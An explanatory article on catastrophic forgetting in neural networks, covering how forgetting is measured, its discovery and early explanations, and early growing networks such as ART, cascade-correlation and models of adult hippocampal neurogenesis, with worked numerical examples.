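# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and adding new units to deep layers as a remedy

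## How a neural network stores what it learns, and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt, large loss of previously learned performance when an artificial neural network trains on something new. The usual explanation is that old and new learning share the same weights, the adjustable numbers that store everything the network has learned, so fitting the new material overwrites the old. One remedy, modeled on the birth of new neurons in the adult brain, adds units to the layers of a trained network to learn the new material and keeps the old units fixed. Adding units to a network after training has begun is generally called growth. Whether growth preserves old performance, and whether the new units are responsible, depends partly on what a network stores and partly on how researchers measure forgetting.

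### Units, weights and representations

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units sit in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. A deep layer is one far from the input. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer.

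A network learns by changing its weights, and the standard method is gradient descent. The network produces an output for a training example, and a formula expresses the gap between that output and the correct one as a single number, the error. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The error depends only on the current training data, so once the old examples are gone, a step can ruin the network's answers to them without raising the error. This happened in the 1989 arithmetic experiment that gave catastrophic forgetting its name. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traced forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets these networks generalise and cope with degraded input. Forgetting is therefore hard to remove without losing some of these abilities.

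An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input passes through layers that shrink to a narrow middle and then widen again to the original size. The deep layers of an autoencoder are those near this middle. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so a middle layer of, say, 30 units cannot copy every value, and the network has to find regularities that let a few numbers represent many pixels. The reconstruction error measures how closely the output matches the input. It is the sum of the squared differences between them, E = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where x is the input and x̂ the output. An input of (1, 0) that comes back as (0.8, 0.1) has an error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The images need no labels, and forgetting can be measured directly as a rise in the error on inputs that the network used to reproduce well.

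### Forgetting with two weights

A linear unit with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (0.5, 0.5). For input A = (1, 1) the output is 1, which is correct. The unit is then trained on input B = (1, 0), whose correct answer is 0 but whose output is 0.5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second input of B is 0, so only the first weight changes, shrinking step by step to 0. With the weights now at (0, 0.5), the output for B is correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. This happened because A and B both use the first weight, even though the new data contained no evidence that the old answer was wrong.

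The weights (0, 1) would have served both inputs, and training on A and B together finds them. Training on B alone stops short, for a reason that Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, set out in general form. When many settings of the weights fit the current task, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the setting nearest to where it started:

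w_new = w_old + X⁺(y − X w_old)

Here X holds the task's inputs and y its correct answers. The pseudo-inverse of X, written X⁺, turns an error in the output into the smallest change of weights that removes it. For B the formula gives (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 0) × (0 − 0.5) = (0, 0.5). That point is 0.5 away from the old weights, closer than (0, 1), which is about 0.71 away. The closest point that fits B need not fit A, so staying close to the old weights doesn't guarantee that the network keeps what it learned from A.

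How much damage this does depends on the angle between the inputs. Evron and colleagues proved that learning two tasks in sequence is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the tasks' correct answers, only if their inputs overlap completely or lie at right angles. When each task has several inputs, every angle between the two sets must be 0 or 90 degrees. For a single pass over two tasks, their worst-case bound on forgetting peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between A and B.

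Retraining on A moves the weights to (0.25, 0.75), and another round on B moves them to (0, 0.75). As the rounds alternate, the answer for A after each round on B goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and on towards 1. Evron and colleagues showed that alternating between two tasks always converges in this way if some setting of the weights fits both, though it can be very slow when the tasks are nearly alike. For longer series in random order, *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Koren, Soudry and Srebro, 2025) bounds the forgetting by a quantity that shrinks inversely with the fourth root of the number of training rounds, however many weights the model has. These guarantees do not apply if the model never returns to old tasks, and the 2022 analysis includes a series of tasks, each seen once, after which the model has lost almost everything. All these theorems are about linear models, and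 they carry over to deep networks only when the networks are very wide and their training behaves almost linearly.

In deep networks too, joint training succeeds where training in sequence fails. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, stress that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so forgetting does not come from a lack of capacity, meaning how much a network of a given size can represent. This complicates the case for growth as a remedy, because adding units adds capacity, and a network that forgets may already have enough. If new units help, the reason may be that the network can store new learning in their weights instead of changing the old ones.

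Because joint training works, replay mixes old examples, either stored or generated, into the training on new ones. This takes extra storage and computing time, and privacy rules sometimes forbid keeping the old data. Freezing instead prevents chosen weights from changing during further training. In the two-weight example, freezing both weights keeps the answer for A at 1 but leaves the answer for B at 0.5 unless a new unit corrects it. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old learning intact and staying able to learn new things the stability-plasticity dilemma. Any method that scores well on retention therefore also needs testing on new learning, and vice versa.

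### Three test settings

A claim that a network remembers its old tasks can mean quite different things, depending on what the network must infer at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) distinguished three settings in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, and van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) later measured the differences between them in *Three types of incremental learning*. Their simplest test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network learns the ten digits as five tasks in sequence, with two digits per task, and is then tested on images from all five.

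In task-incremental learning, the network receives a label at test time that identifies which task each input belongs to. If the tasks are pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, the label identifies the pair and the network only has to choose between its two digits. Domain-incremental learning withholds the label but keeps the same outputs for every task. In this example, the network has to classify each digit as even or odd. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new classes to one shared output, and the network has to pick the right digit out of all ten.

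| Setting | Question at test time | Trained in sequence | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task label given | Which digit of this known pair? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| No label, same outputs | First or second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| New classes, one shared output | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

With the shared output, a network that recognised the last pair of digits perfectly and got every earlier digit wrong would score 20%. On the even-or-odd question, a network that was perfect on the last pair and guessed at random on the other four pairs would score 60%. Van de Ven and colleagues found almost exactly these scores after sequential training, so in these two settings ordinary training left next to nothing usable from the first four tasks. Replaying just 100 stored images per digit, out of roughly 6,000, raised the score with the shared output to 88.8%.

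The setting with a task label is the easiest because the label cuts the choice from ten digits to two, and the network never has to compare digits it did not see together in training. The label also allows each task to have its own output units, or its own network, which rules out forgetting. Five small separate networks with the same total number of weights as a single network reached 99.6%. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that separate networks are the proper baseline here, and that beating a single network trained in sequence proves little. A method that gives every task new units, freezes the old ones and uses the task label to pick the right set also cannot forget, so the interesting questions are how much larger the network becomes and whether the tasks help one another.

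How much the label helps depends on the tasks. In a second test from 2019, every task contained all ten digits but scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. Ordinary sequential training scored 81.8% with the label and 78.5% without it. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that the label helped so little because it was used at the output layer, while knowledge of the scrambling would be more useful near the input. Scores improved when they used the label in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output.

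### Measures of forgetting

After the network learns each new task, most studies test it on all the tasks it has learned so far and record the results in a triangular table. The accuracies below are invented.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 94% | 95% | – |
| Task 3 | 60% | 75% | 96% |

Average accuracy after the last task is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 75 + 96) / 3 = 77%. The standard measure of forgetting comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). It is the drop from the network's best accuracy on a task before the latest round of training to its present accuracy, averaged over all tasks except the latest. Accuracy has dropped 34 points on task 1, from a peak of 94%, and 20 points on task 2, so the average drop is 27 points.

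An older measure, backward transfer, is the change from the accuracy the network had right after first learning each task. On the same table it gives −25 points, because it leaves out the four points that task 1 gained during training on task 2 and then lost. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines both measures and a relative version that divides the lost accuracy by the accuracy first reached, so that hard and easy tasks can be compared.

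Average accuracy can hide opposite failures. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network with 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that kept 100% on the old task but learned nothing new. The drop from peak can also mislead, because a network can't forget a task it never learned. *Forget About It* (2025) therefore also reports acquisition, the average accuracy on each task right after training on it. In the table, this is the average of the diagonal: (90 + 95 + 96) / 3, or about 94%. Acquisition is most important to check for methods that freeze a large part of a network, because poor learning of new tasks can make their forgetting scores look excellent.

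When tasks share an output, accuracy on the early tasks falls as classes accumulate even if the network has forgotten nothing, because telling a 0 from nine other digits is harder than telling it from a 1. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) relies mainly on average accuracy for that reason.

All of these measures test what the network can do now, whereas relearning time, or "savings", measures how much faster it masters old material the second time. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, took the idea from the psychology of human memory. Their network's accuracy on its first set of problems had fallen to 12.5%, and five passes of retraining brought it back to 97.5%. Fast relearning alone doesn't show that a memory survived, because the network might have learned any similar problems as quickly. So they mixed the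 old problems with an equally hard new set. The network did about as well on both over the first five passes, and did better on the old problems only over the first 25. The savings were real but smaller than the quick recovery suggests, and French notes that later work found cases of forgetting that were not shallow in this way.

Measuring forgetting by accuracy or by relearning time can change which training method appears to forget least. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four variants of gradient descent on two tasks made from handwritten digits. RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the old task, while plain gradient descent gave the greatest savings in relearning time. On a harder set of clothing images, all four kept less than 0.1% accuracy, so accuracy could not rank them, but their relearning times still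 differed. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

Two studies found savings in much larger networks. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. After the switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% of a version that received shuffled audio and could only guess from the preceding text. Models that had lost their first language in this way still relearned it 14% faster than models without that early exposure learned it. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a small language model and then trained it on other facts. Restoring a partly forgotten fact took about 18% fewer updates than teaching a new one. The advantage remained when the model had already seen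 the new fact's name and answer words but not the link between them, so familiar vocabulary does not explain it. Zhou could not test complete forgetting because the one procedure that came close to erasing the facts also wrecked the model.

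## The discovery of catastrophic forgetting and its first explanation, 1989 to 1999

In the 1980s, researchers usually trained a network on all its examples together, in random order. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) instead trained one in stages, because they assumed children learn arithmetic that way.

### The arithmetic experiment

Their network had 28 input units, a hidden layer of 50 units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two digits in a problem, and the other four coded the operation, such as addition. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 3 and 4 shared two units, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none. The output units coded the two digits of the answer in the same way. The network learned all the addition problems when they were presented mixed together.

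McCloskey and Cohen then taught a new copy of the network the 17 "ones" facts, which are the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. A single pass through the twos cut its score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. The score fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

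Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network with 16 problems in each set and saw the same collapse. On average over five runs, the number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They got similar results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, so enlarging the hidden layer did not solve the problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Catastrophic interference*, McCloskey and Cohen had tried several fixes without success, including freezing some of the weights.

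### Comparisons with people and animals

People also forget when new learning conflicts with old, but usually more slowly. Barnes and Underwood (1959) taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list to use. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list after they had mastered the second. The network lost practically all of the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second.

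The contrast between neural networks and people is weaker for physical skills. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* describes a movement task in which people showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and appeared immune to it under others.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting in networks that had to recognise items they had studied one after another. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or changed erratically with further learning, when it should have improved. Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) described a related failure in networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. After learning enough patterns, such a network can reproduce almost anything, including patterns it has never received, so a small reconstruction error no longer shows that an input is familiar.

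Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the forgetting was largely due to the training schedule, since schools do not teach the ones problems and then drop them. They introduced new sets of sums over five stages while gradually phasing out the old ones. The network still got 91% of the ones problems right 35 passes after it had last trained on them, with 2,730 trials on other problems in between. A little review was effective because the network could relearn lost material quickly, as their savings tests had shown. In another test, they took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 short English words and trained it on "pint" 20 times. Its pronunciation of "tint" got worse, but two more trials on "tint" brought the error below its original level.

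This schedule works only if the old problems keep coming back for a while. Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged that their objection is also weaker against Ratcliff's results, because memory experiments with people do present items in strict sequence.

Relearning is not always fast, either. In the late 1990s André Ferrara trained rats to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. The rats adjusted no faster to the second change than to the first, which suggests that the original learning was gone. The comparison is loose, because the first change shortened the interval and the second lengthened it. Unlike these rats, those that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

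### Forgetting as overlap

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) traced forgetting to overlap between representations in the hidden layer. To measure the overlap between two inputs, French took the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaged these values over the layer. For the activation patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of 0.

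Overlap matters because the more active a hidden unit is, the more gradient descent changes the weights leading out of it. If a unit is almost inactive for a new input, these weights barely change, and in the networks French used, the weights leading into the unit barely changed either, so old answers that depend on the unit are fairly safe. If the unit is highly active for both old and new inputs, learning the new answer changes weights that the old answer depends on.

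A look-up table stores every item in its own place, so it can add new items without disturbing old ones, but it can't produce an answer for an input it hasn't stored. A network that spreads every item over all its units can generalise but forgets badly. French looked for something between these extremes, where each item uses several units but not most of them.

French's remedy, activation sharpening, adds a step to ordinary training. After an input reaches the hidden layer, the method picks out the k most active units, raises their activations slightly and lowers all the others:

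A_new = A_old + α(1 − A_old) for the k most active units

A_new = A_old − αA_old for the other units

With α = 0.2, an activation of 0.6 in the first group rises to 0.68, while one of 0.5 in the second group falls to 0.4. The method treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights between the input and hidden layers to reduce it. It then trains the network on the output as usual. Over many rounds, each input comes to activate a few units strongly and the rest weakly.

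French tested this on a network with eight input units, eight hidden units and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, and French counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. Over twenty runs, a network with ordinary training needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three, the average was 175, and sharpening four or five gave no benefit. French stopped any run that reached 500 cycles, so the higher averages may be too low. The test measured relearning time, so it does not show how many old answers a sharpened network could still give without retraining.

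Sharpening two units may have worked best because it allows enough distinct patterns. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to choose one strongly active unit, too few for twelve associations, but 28 ways to choose two. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every input its own combination.

In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a 1993 workshop, French wrote that sharpening failed on large data sets because it left too few possible representations. A larger layer would help, since sixteen units allow 120 pairs. So although extra hidden units made little difference in the arithmetic network, they could help a network that keeps its representations separate.

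### Other ways to reduce overlap, and their cost

At the same workshop, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky presented a way to reduce overlap between inputs. Networks usually coded each feature of an input as 0 or 1, and Lewandowsky used −1 and 1 instead. For example, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) overlap, because multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 1. In the new code they become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the same sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The two inputs are now orthogonal (at right angles), which is one of the cases in which a linear model forgets nothing. The new code significantly reduced interference, but it doesn't make every pair of inputs orthogonal, and nobody had a general method for finding a code that would.

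Kortge (1990) changed the learning rule but not the network. The network learned to reproduce its inputs, and Kortge measured novelty as the difference between an input and the network's reproduction of it. The rule changed weights more where novelty was greater, so it disturbed features less if the network already handled them well.

Pretraining gave some of the strongest results. Phil Hetherington told the workshop that interference almost disappeared when a network had already learned many items of the same kind. The earlier training made the network's representations of new items overlap less. Pretraining depends on regularities shared by the old and new material, so it helps little with arbitrary pairs like those in the word-list experiments.

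Researchers disagreed about how much these remedies harmed generalisation. In 1991 French expected some loss, because a sharpened network applies less information to each new input, but he had not yet measured it. According to French's workshop report, activation sharpening reduced interference in Lewandowsky's simulations without making generalisation worse. Generalisation did suffer in models where each hidden unit responds only to a fixed, narrow range of inputs and the designer removes the overlap between these ranges. The loss therefore seemed to depend on how a method separated the representations.

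### A fast store and a slow store

McClelland and colleagues argued that overlap was too useful to remove. Their main example was a network, first built by the psychologist David Rumelhart, that learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After 500 passes through the facts, it had similar internal representations for similar things. They also described a test in which the network learned only which categories a sparrow belongs to, mixed in with the old facts. It gave the sparrow a representation close to those of the robin and the canary. Because of this overlap, facts about other birds carried over, and the network gave the right answers about what sparrows have and can do.

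The same sharing caused errors when the network learned about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly. Training on penguins alone was quick, but the network began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could also swim but not fly. When McClelland and colleagues mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, learning was much slower but did very little damage to what the network had already learned, because training gradually adjusted its representations of the other birds to accommodate the exception.

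They proposed that the brain avoids this conflict by using two memory stores. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns an experience quickly and represents it with a small share of its cells, so the representations of even similar experiences overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping representations. During rest, sleep and later recall, the hippocampus reactivates its memories, and each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex a little. The neocortex therefore acquires new memories gradually, interleaved with other experiences.

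Evidence for the theory came partly from studies of brain damage. People with damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions often lose recent memories but keep old ones. In some animal experiments, a lesion within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, while animals lesioned later remembered much more. Ordinary fading cannot explain why the older memories survived better. In recordings from rats, hippocampal cells that were active together during exploration were also active together when the animals later rested or slept. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged, however, that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reactivates memories in the neocortex.

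### Rehearsal with invented patterns

In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997), French took up a practical problem that the two-store theory left unsolved. Even if new information reaches the neocortex slowly, it can still destroy old memories unless something keeps refreshing them, and the original experience is often no longer available to do this. French, for example, could vividly remember his grandfather's kitchen table after twenty years without seeing it, despite having seen thousands of other tables since.

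Robins (1995) found a way to rehearse without the original examples. Before a network learns something new, the method feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. These input-output pairs, called pseudopatterns, sample the network's current behavior. Mixing them into the new training data pushes the network to keep giving the same outputs while it learns. This technique, pseudorehearsal, reduces forgetting considerably, though not as much as rehearsing the real examples. It was the forerunner of later methods that replay generated examples.

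A network with little spare capacity can't both learn a new input and keep its responses to the pseudopatterns. In the two-weight example, the unit has weights of (0.5, 0.5) before it learns input B. Two pseudopatterns that are not multiples of each other fix both weights at those values, but B needs the first weight to be 0. The pseudopatterns preserve everything the unit currently does, including its wrong answer to B. Larger networks have more freedom, but French warned that training might never settle if there were too many pseudopatterns.

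French combined pseudopatterns with the idea of two stores in the pseudo-recurrent network. One part of the network learns new material, and the other holds what the system has learned so far. For each new item, the storage part generates pseudopatterns from random inputs, and the learning part trains on these together with the item. Once it has learned them all, its weights replace those in storage. The network forgot gradually, and the representations in storage came to use fewer active units without a special rule such as sharpening. Ans and Rousset (1997) independently built a similar system.

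By 1999 the usual view was that a remedy had to separate new learning from old without losing the generalisation that shared weights allow. French noted that some older memory models already did this by keeping representations apart and using stored ones to shape new learning. One of them, Sparse Distributed Memory, has a million storage locations and spreads each item over about a thousand of them. It forgets little until it holds somewhat under 100,000 items. Beyond that, the items overlap so much that the memory begins to lose old ones and cannot store new ones properly.

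## Early growing networks and the theory of new neurons in the brain, 1987 to 2011

A network can give unfamiliar material its own units instead of spreading every item over a fixed set of storage locations. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg built this idea into adaptive resonance theory (ART), a family of networks that sort inputs into categories and start a new category when no existing one fits. Grossberg had named the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980, and Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) proposed ART as a solution in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*.

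### A new unit for an unfamiliar input

ART 1, the version they published in 1987, takes inputs made of zeros and ones. Each category has one unit, whose weights hold a prototype: the features that the category's members have in common. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set out the procedure. The network compares an input with every prototype and picks the category that responds most strongly. It then checks how much of the input the prototype covers:

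match = (active features shared by input and prototype) / (active features in the input)

If the match reaches a threshold called vigilance, the input joins the category, and the category's prototype drops any feature the input lacks. Otherwise, the network rules out that category and tries the next best. If no category matches well enough, the network assigns the input a new unit.

Suppose the only prototype is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). They share two of the input's three active features, so the match is 0.67. With vigilance at 0.6, the network puts the input in that prototype's category and shrinks the prototype to (1, 1, 0, 0). With vigilance at 0.8, the network leaves the prototype unchanged and adds a new unit for the input.

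Raising the vigilance therefore produces more and narrower categories. Instead of fixing the number of categories in advance, the user has to choose the vigilance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues describe as difficult. ARTMAP, a version trained on labeled examples, automatically raises the vigilance after a wrong prediction, just enough to start a search for a better category.

Only one category learns from each input, so the other prototypes don't change. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) describes ART algorithms as "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting". Whether that is right depends on how forgetting is defined. Brito da Silva and colleagues call a network stable if no prototype returns to an earlier value after changing and if an endless stream of inputs produces a finite number of categories. ART 1 prototypes can lose features but never regain them, so they cannot return to an earlier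 value.

An old input can still lose its category. In the example with vigilance at 0.6, suppose the next input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The prototype (1, 1, 0, 0) includes the input's only 1, so the input joins the category and the prototype shrinks to (1, 0, 0, 0). The original pattern (1, 1, 1, 0) now has a match of only 0.33, below the required 0.6, so the network will treat it as unfamiliar. Categories stabilize if the inputs are presented repeatedly, but the network can't repair the damage if the old inputs never return.

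Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in a later article also called *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, explained that a "new" unit in the early versions was one that the network already had but had not yet committed to a category, so learning could continue only until these units ran out. Later implementations create units as needed, as does the Grow-When-Required network, which follows a similar rule.

ART also gives up much of the sharing that McClelland and colleagues valued. Because only one unit is active per input, learning about robins does not change the weights that represent canaries. Grossberg also did not think every kind of learning should resist forgetting. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013), he argued that an adult should not keep the movement commands that suited an infant's body, and that the brain needs a different kind of learning for movement.

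### Growing a network one unit at a time

Cascade-correlation adds units to a network that learns from correct answers, and several of its units can respond to the same input. Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, designed it mainly to speed up training. In ordinary training, all the hidden units change at once, so each adapts to a problem that the others keep changing. Several units may move to fix the largest error, then move on to the next one and bring the first error back. Fahlman and Lebiere avoided this by training hidden units one at a time and freezing each one after it was trained.

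The network starts with no hidden units, only direct connections from the inputs to the outputs. Training adjusts these weights until the error stops falling. If the error is still too large, the method creates a candidate unit that receives all the inputs but does not yet affect the outputs. It then adjusts the candidate's incoming weights to make this score as large as possible:

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

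Here Vₚ is the candidate's activation on training example p, and Eₚₒ is the error that remains at output o on that example. V̄ and Ēₒ are their averages over all the examples. The inner sum measures covariance, which is how much the activation and the error rise and fall together. A candidate scores well if its activation follows the remaining error, because the network can cancel some of that error by giving the unit an outgoing weight of the opposite sign. The formula ignores the sign of the covariance because the outgoing weight can be positive or negative.

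When S stops improving, the method inserts the candidate into the network, freezes its incoming weights and retrains all the weights leading to the outputs. It repeats the cycle until the error is small enough. Each new unit receives signals from the inputs and all the earlier hidden units, so it forms a layer of its own and can build on features the network has already learned. Fahlman and Lebiere usually trained four to eight candidates side by side, from different starting weights, and kept the best.

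The main test of cascade-correlation was to tell apart two interlocking spirals, using 194 points. It succeeded in all 100 runs, adding between 12 and 19 hidden units and taking 1,700 passes through the data on average. The best earlier result with standard training took 20,000 passes, in a network with three hidden layers of five units each. The gap in computation was larger, at about 19 million multiplications against 1.1 billion, partly because the growing network was small for much of its training.

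Fahlman and Lebiere also recommended the method for learning in stages. Later training never changes a hidden unit's incoming weights, so a feature remains available once the network has learned it. They acknowledged that new examples could alter the output weights, but said that these would be "quickly restored" when the network returned to the original problem. They predicted fast relearning, so the network could still give wrong answers to the original problem until it was retrained. They did not test this prediction, as the training set stayed the same throughout each of their experiments.

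### What freezing protects

In the two-weight example, learning to answer 0 for B = (1, 0) cut the unit's answer for A = (1, 1) from 1 to 0.5. Freezing both weights at 0.5 and adding a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) avoids this loss. The new unit outputs 0 for A and 1 for B, so an outgoing weight of −0.5 lowers the answer for B from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the answer for A at 1.

If the new unit computes only x₁, it outputs 1 for both inputs. The outgoing weight of −0.5 that corrects B then also lowers the answer for A to 0.5. The network has forgotten as much as it did without a new unit, although none of its old weights has changed.

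| Old weights | New unit | Answer for A (should be 1) | Answer for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on B | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frozen | None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Frozen | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen | x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trained on B | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.75 | 0 |

Freezing preserves old outputs only if the new units stay inactive on old inputs. ART 1 ensures this by letting only one category respond at a time. A network in which many units contribute to the same output needs another way to keep the new units inactive on old inputs.

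The last row of the table is closest to cascade-correlation, which freezes hidden units but keeps training the direct connections from input to output. Gradient descent then splits the correction for B equally between the first old weight and the new unit's outgoing weight, so adding the unit only halves the damage to A.

Cascade-correlation would pick the better of the two new units if it could train on A and B together. With the old weights at (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0 on A and 0.5 on B. The unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) scores (−0.5)(−0.25) + (0.5)(0.25) = 0.25, while the unit that computes x₁ has the same activation on both inputs and scores 0. With B alone, both units score 0 because each activation and error equals its own average. A larger set of new examples would give the candidates different scores, but these still would not show which candidates are inactive on the old inputs.

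### New neurons in the hippocampus

While engineers were adding units to networks, biologists were studying the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that adds neurons naturally. Altman and Das reported in 1965 that rats produce new neurons there as adults. Young adult rats make about 9,000 new cells a day in this region, and roughly 60% of them survive the first four weeks. Production drops steeply with age. For a time, the young neurons strengthen their connections more easily than the old ones do.

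Wiskott, Rasch and Kempermann (2006), in *A functional hypothesis for adult hippocampal neurogenesis*, proposed that new neurons in the adult hippocampus prevent catastrophic forgetting. In the standard model of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus converts patterns into a compact code, and the neighbouring area CA3 stores them in that code. An animal that moves to a new environment needs a code suited to it, but if the dentate gyrus changes its code, the animal may no longer be able to read memories stored in the old one. Wiskott and colleagues suggested that old neurons stay stable to preserve the old code, while new neurons learn the features it lacks. The 2016 algorithm neurogenesis deep learning later drew on this hypothesis as an analogy.

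Very few new neurons could be enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Wiskott and colleagues distinguished new stimuli, which combine familiar features, from novel stimuli, which contain features that have never been learned. For an English reader, an unfamiliar English word is new but made of known letters, while a Chinese character is novel. On this account, only novel stimuli require new neurons, and an animal meets most of them early in life.

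They tested the idea in a linear autoencoder with 60 inputs, 60 outputs and a small hidden layer that stood for the dentate gyrus. Patterns from environment A varied mainly along 15 directions, and the remaining 45 directions contained only weak noise. Environment B had the same statistics, but with all its directions rotated at random. The simulated animal lived in A, moved to B and then returned to A. Wiskott and colleagues compared three ways of adapting the encoder, which is the set of weights between the input and hidden layers:

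- The network adapts 20 hidden units to A and then freezes them.
- It adapts 15 units to A, freezes them and adds five that adapt to B.
- It adapts 20 units to A and then readapts all of them to B.

In every case the decoder, which turns the hidden layer's code back into a full pattern, adapted completely to the current environment. An error of 0 means perfect reproduction, and a network that always output zeros would have an error of 1.

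| Error | 20 units, frozen | 15 frozen, 5 added | 20 units, all readapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, while living in A | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| B, after adapting to B | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| A, on returning from B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Memories stored in A, recalled after adapting to B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.69 |

The growing network retained by far the most of what it had learned in A and did reasonably well in B. The fully readapted network did best in B, but its recall of old memories was worse than if it had output zeros, because it decoded patterns stored in the old code as if they were in the new one.

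Freezing the encoder did not protect the network that had 20 units from the start. Its error on A doubled because the decoder had adapted to B and no longer decoded the frozen encoder's output for A correctly. As in the two-weight example, changes to later weights can make an answer wrong even if the earlier weights stay fixed. Adding units reduced the damage because the decoder could rely less on A's units to represent B.

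The new units' low activity on patterns from A also helped. Wiskott and colleagues set these units' incoming weights at right angles to those of the old units, so any pattern that the old units fully represented produced no activity in the new ones. Without this constraint, the error in recalling stored memories rose from 0.45 to 0.56.

All three networks ended with 20 hidden units, so their final size does not explain the difference between them. An earlier version of the work, *What is the functional role of adult neurogenesis in the hippocampus?* (Wiskott, Rasch and Kempermann, 2004), also included a control that grew from 15 units to 20 and then readapted all 20 to B. When it returned to A, it had the same error as the network that had started with 20 units and readapted them all. In this model, adding units without freezing the old ones gave no protection in a familiar environment.

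The set-up favoured growth in one respect. Environment A had 15 informative directions, and the growing network started with exactly 15 units. Each of the other 45 directions held 1/135 of the total variation, so five more units could lower the error by only 5/135, or about 0.04. Saving those five units for environment B therefore added very little to the error in A. The added error would be larger in a network that started with too few units for its first environment.

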